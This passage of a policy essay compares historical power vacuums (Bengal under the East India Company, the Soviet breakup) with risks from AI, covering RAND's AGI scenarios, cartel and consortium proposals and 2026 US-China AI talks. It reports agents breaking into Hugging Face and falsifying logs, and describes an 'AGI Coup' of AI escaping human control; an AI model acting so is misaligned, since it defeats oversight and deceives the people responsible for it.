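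The most dangerous gap in Bengal opened after the East India Company took over. From 1765 the Company had the revenue and the strongest army, while the nawab remained responsible for policing and criminal justice without the means to do either properly. When the rains failed in 1769, neither organised much relief, and the Company went on collecting most of its taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought the famine had killed a third of the population. Some historians think this is too high, but the deaths probably ran into the millions.

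The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked the British government for a loan, which let Parliament impose conditions. An act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court, and another in 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament later took away the Company's trading monopolies, and the Crown replaced it as ruler in 1858, after a major rebellion.

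Britain recovered control because the Company depended on it for its charter, credit and naval protection. The emperor had nothing comparable to withhold, and ended up living on a Company pension. The Company's home government could restrain it far more easily than the country where it operated could, and the same is true of AI companies today. But recovering control took Britain 85 years from Parliament's act of 1773, and it transferred power to London, not back to Bengal.

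### The end of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries in December 1991, four months after a failed coup in Moscow. Different successors took over its functions, some much faster than others.

| Soviet function | Who took it over | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the UN Security Council | Russia | Almost no time |
| Ordinary government | The 15 former republics | Almost no time in most places, but years in Tajikistan and several regions at war |
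| Control of the currency | Several central banks at once, then each country separately | About 18 months |
| Protection of businesses in Russia | Criminal groups, then security firms and the state | Most of the 1990s |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Russia, with American financial help | No clear break in central command |

When the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary government survived in most places because the republics already had their own borders, ministries and parliaments. Several of the new presidents had run the same republic for the Communist Party. Wars followed where people disputed who the successor was, as in Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh.

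The rouble had too many authorities instead of none. Only Russia could print the notes, but other countries' central banks could still create credit in roubles. Each country got the full benefit of its own lending and shared the resulting inflation with the others. Russia ended most of this in 1993 by withdrawing the old notes.

In Russia, businesses could seldom rely on the courts to collect a debt. The sociologist Vadim Volkov describes in *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002) how they paid criminal groups for a "roof", meaning protection from other gangs and help settling disputes. The murder rate roughly doubled between 1991 and 1994. Legal security firms, many staffed by former police and KGB officers, later took over much of the protection work, and the state then reasserted its authority.

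Foreign powers moved into the Soviet sphere of influence more slowly. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the American-led NATO alliance in 1999, and the three Baltic states followed in 2004. Russia kept troops in Moldova and Georgia, where they helped breakaway regions survive.

The nuclear arsenal was the greatest danger. The Soviet Union had roughly 27,000 warheads, thousands of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and the United States paid for much of the work of securing and dismantling the weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. The last warheads outside Russia left Belarus in November 1996. Thieves stole some nuclear material, and Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, but nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete warhead.

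This success depended on conditions that might not apply to AI. Officials could count the warheads, most of the guards stayed at their posts, and a rival superpower wanted the transfer to succeed. If a government or company holding a dangerous AI model collapsed, an employee could copy the model and leave the original in place, and nobody could prove that every copy was back under control.

### Who holds power in RAND's scenarios

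*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures, grouped by whether one actor or several lead AGI development and by what happens to American power. Sorting them instead by who ends up in control makes it easier to tell a power vacuum from a shift of power.

| Scenario | Who ends up holding power | Vacuum or shift? |
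|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies | Shift |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, roughly equal | Shift |
| The New '90s | The United States, whose government directly controls AI development | Shift |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China, while the United States struggles at home and withdraws abroad | Shift, with possible vacuums where America withdraws |
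| The Corked Bottle | Existing states, under a treaty that America and China both secretly evade | Neither |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems that have escaped human control | Shift |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups, none in control | Partial vacuum |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Unclear, after China takes drastic action to avoid falling behind | Depends on the war |

States remain in charge in five of the eight scenarios. Even the AGI Coup, which would be a catastrophe for most people, does not leave a power vacuum, because AI systems clearly succeed states and direct much of global policy.

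The Wild Frontier scenario comes closest to the fear that governments will lose control without anyone replacing them. Advanced chips become widely available, and powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them or AGI proves cheap to build. Criminals, radicals, companies and hostile states can then all cause trouble at once, leaving governments short of resources to respond. Part of this scenario fits current evidence, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, but the enormous cost of the largest data centres doesn't fit it.

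Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact, not their probability, so one scenario in eight does not mean a one-in-eight chance. They also assumed that AGI would transform the world. They drew on earlier writing and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, who may have paid less attention to how governments survive a crisis.

### Where AI could open a vacuum

A practical way to distinguish a power vacuum from a shift in power is to check whether anyone enforces contracts, investigates crimes or defends the border. If a new authority does the job, power has shifted, even if that authority is unwelcome. If nobody does it, or several rivals claim to and none can enforce its decisions, there is a vacuum.

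A power vacuum could open in a state that loses its protector. Suppose the United States withdrew its troops from an ally but continued to supply the AI that ran the ally's air defences. In Graefrath's terms this would be delegation, and it might increase American authority, because Washington could disable the defences without moving troops. If Washington also cut off the AI, delegation would become abandonment within hours, whereas an ally would normally have months or years to prepare for an army's departure.

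Most allies would still have functioning governments after losing their protector. They might build nuclear weapons or seek another protector, but their courts and police would keep working. A power vacuum inside a country is more likely where the government depends on foreign support to survive, as Afghanistan's did.

A state could also lose its income. Some countries earn a lot from call centres, bookkeeping and other office work that AI might do more cheaply. Take a government with revenue of 100 that spends 30 on staff (officials, police and soldiers), 25 on debt and 45 on everything else. If revenue falls by 40, it can still pay all its staff, but it has only 5 left for everything else after servicing its debt, or 30 if it defaults. Its people would suffer badly, but the state would probably survive. If revenue fell by 75, it could not pay all its staff even if it cut all other spending,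 and some police and soldiers might start working for someone who could pay them.

Some state functions might fail in every country. Courts have been able to rely on video evidence partly because convincing fakes were difficult to make. If nobody could reliably distinguish real recordings from generated ones, a private company could not take over from the courts, because it would have the same problem. Judges would have to rely more on witnesses and physical evidence, and some crimes would go unpunished.

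Policing autonomous software is a newer problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Investigators could identify a developer in that case, but they might have nobody to hold responsible if agents ran on stolen computers in 30 countries and paid for what they needed with stolen money. Governments would never have had authority over such agents to lose, which makes this case closer to Kassab's Arctic, a space that becomes important before anyone has established control of it.

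Space could become important in the same way if AI made its resources much easier to reach. But a place that nobody owns can still have rules. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and states can agree on limits before a race begins. In 2018, before any commercial fishing had started in the central Arctic Ocean, nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement to ban it there for at least 16 years. Agreement was easier because nobody yet had a business there to protect, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

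AI could also make vacuums shorter. The East India Company needed decades to build up its army and administration in Bengal. A company or neighbouring state with capable AI might be able to offer a failing government a tax office and a police service within weeks. The Soviet republics had governments ready to take over, but people without such a government might not have time to organise one before an outsider arrived.

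### A cartel of states and companies

Several proposals aim to create some authority over AI before a vacuum opens. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They doubt ordinary arms control would work. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons, but they might need an AI system's code, training data and plans for use to find out what it is for, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

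Vaynman and Volpe therefore want to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Cartel members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware and design them so that people can check how they reach decisions. Governments have created visible differences like these before, though often for other reasons. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground.

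The cartel would apply stricter terms to outsiders, who might have to adopt its standards to receive military AI or a security guarantee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly kept India from buying sensitive nuclear technology until 2008. Companies might join because governments are large customers and exclusion is expensive. For example, staying outside the treaty banning chemical weapons could have cost the American chemical industry up to $600 million a year.

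A watermark identifies only systems whose makers include it. A state could put an unmarked civilian model in a drone, so the cartel would still need inspectors able to find it. Vaynman and Volpe also set out demanding conditions in a footnote. Any secret lead gained by cheating would have to be short and fairly small, and the first country to reach AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries.

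Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to break these conditions. A cartel might stabilise a race between near-equals, but a country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to join or obey. A cartel would also do little about failed states or runaway civilian agents.

### Building AGI together

Another approach is for several governments to develop AGI jointly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the strictest version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race among them, but it would also concentrate extraordinary power in the consortium, so a great deal would depend on who controlled it.

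Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to operate communications satellites, is a useful precedent for an AGI consortium. The United States had the best technology, and its representative began with 61 per cent of the votes. Other countries joined because they wanted a service they could not yet build themselves, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation. Permanent agreements limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes, but they took effect only in 1973. An AGI consortium that also took nine years to settle its voting rules might finish well after AGI arrived.

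Karl Mueller suggests in the same RAND collection that a multinational project without China could still reassure the Chinese government if it thought America's allies would have a moderating influence. Votes alone might not give the allies that influence. If the data centres were in Texas, the American government could take control of them whatever the other members decided. Allies would have more influence if some data centres were on their territory, or if the project depended on parts that only they could supply.

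### Talks between the United States and China

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a separate channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China said it respected the American wording but did not clearly adopt it.

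The announcement left most of the practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might not know about an escaped agent and so could not warn Beijing.

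The subjects proposed for the US-China talks on AI are dangers that both countries share. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This fits Root's model, in which growing shared dangers made limited cooperation possible. The two governments still disagree about who should have wider authority. China wants the United Nations to play a central role, whereas the United States has so far emphasised direct talks.

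On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and the two countries were setting up the warning channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes him saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

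Even a fully working channel would not govern AI. It could help one government convince the other that a cyberattack was an accident, but it would not give either government a way to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. It would also work only if both sides were willing to talk during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.
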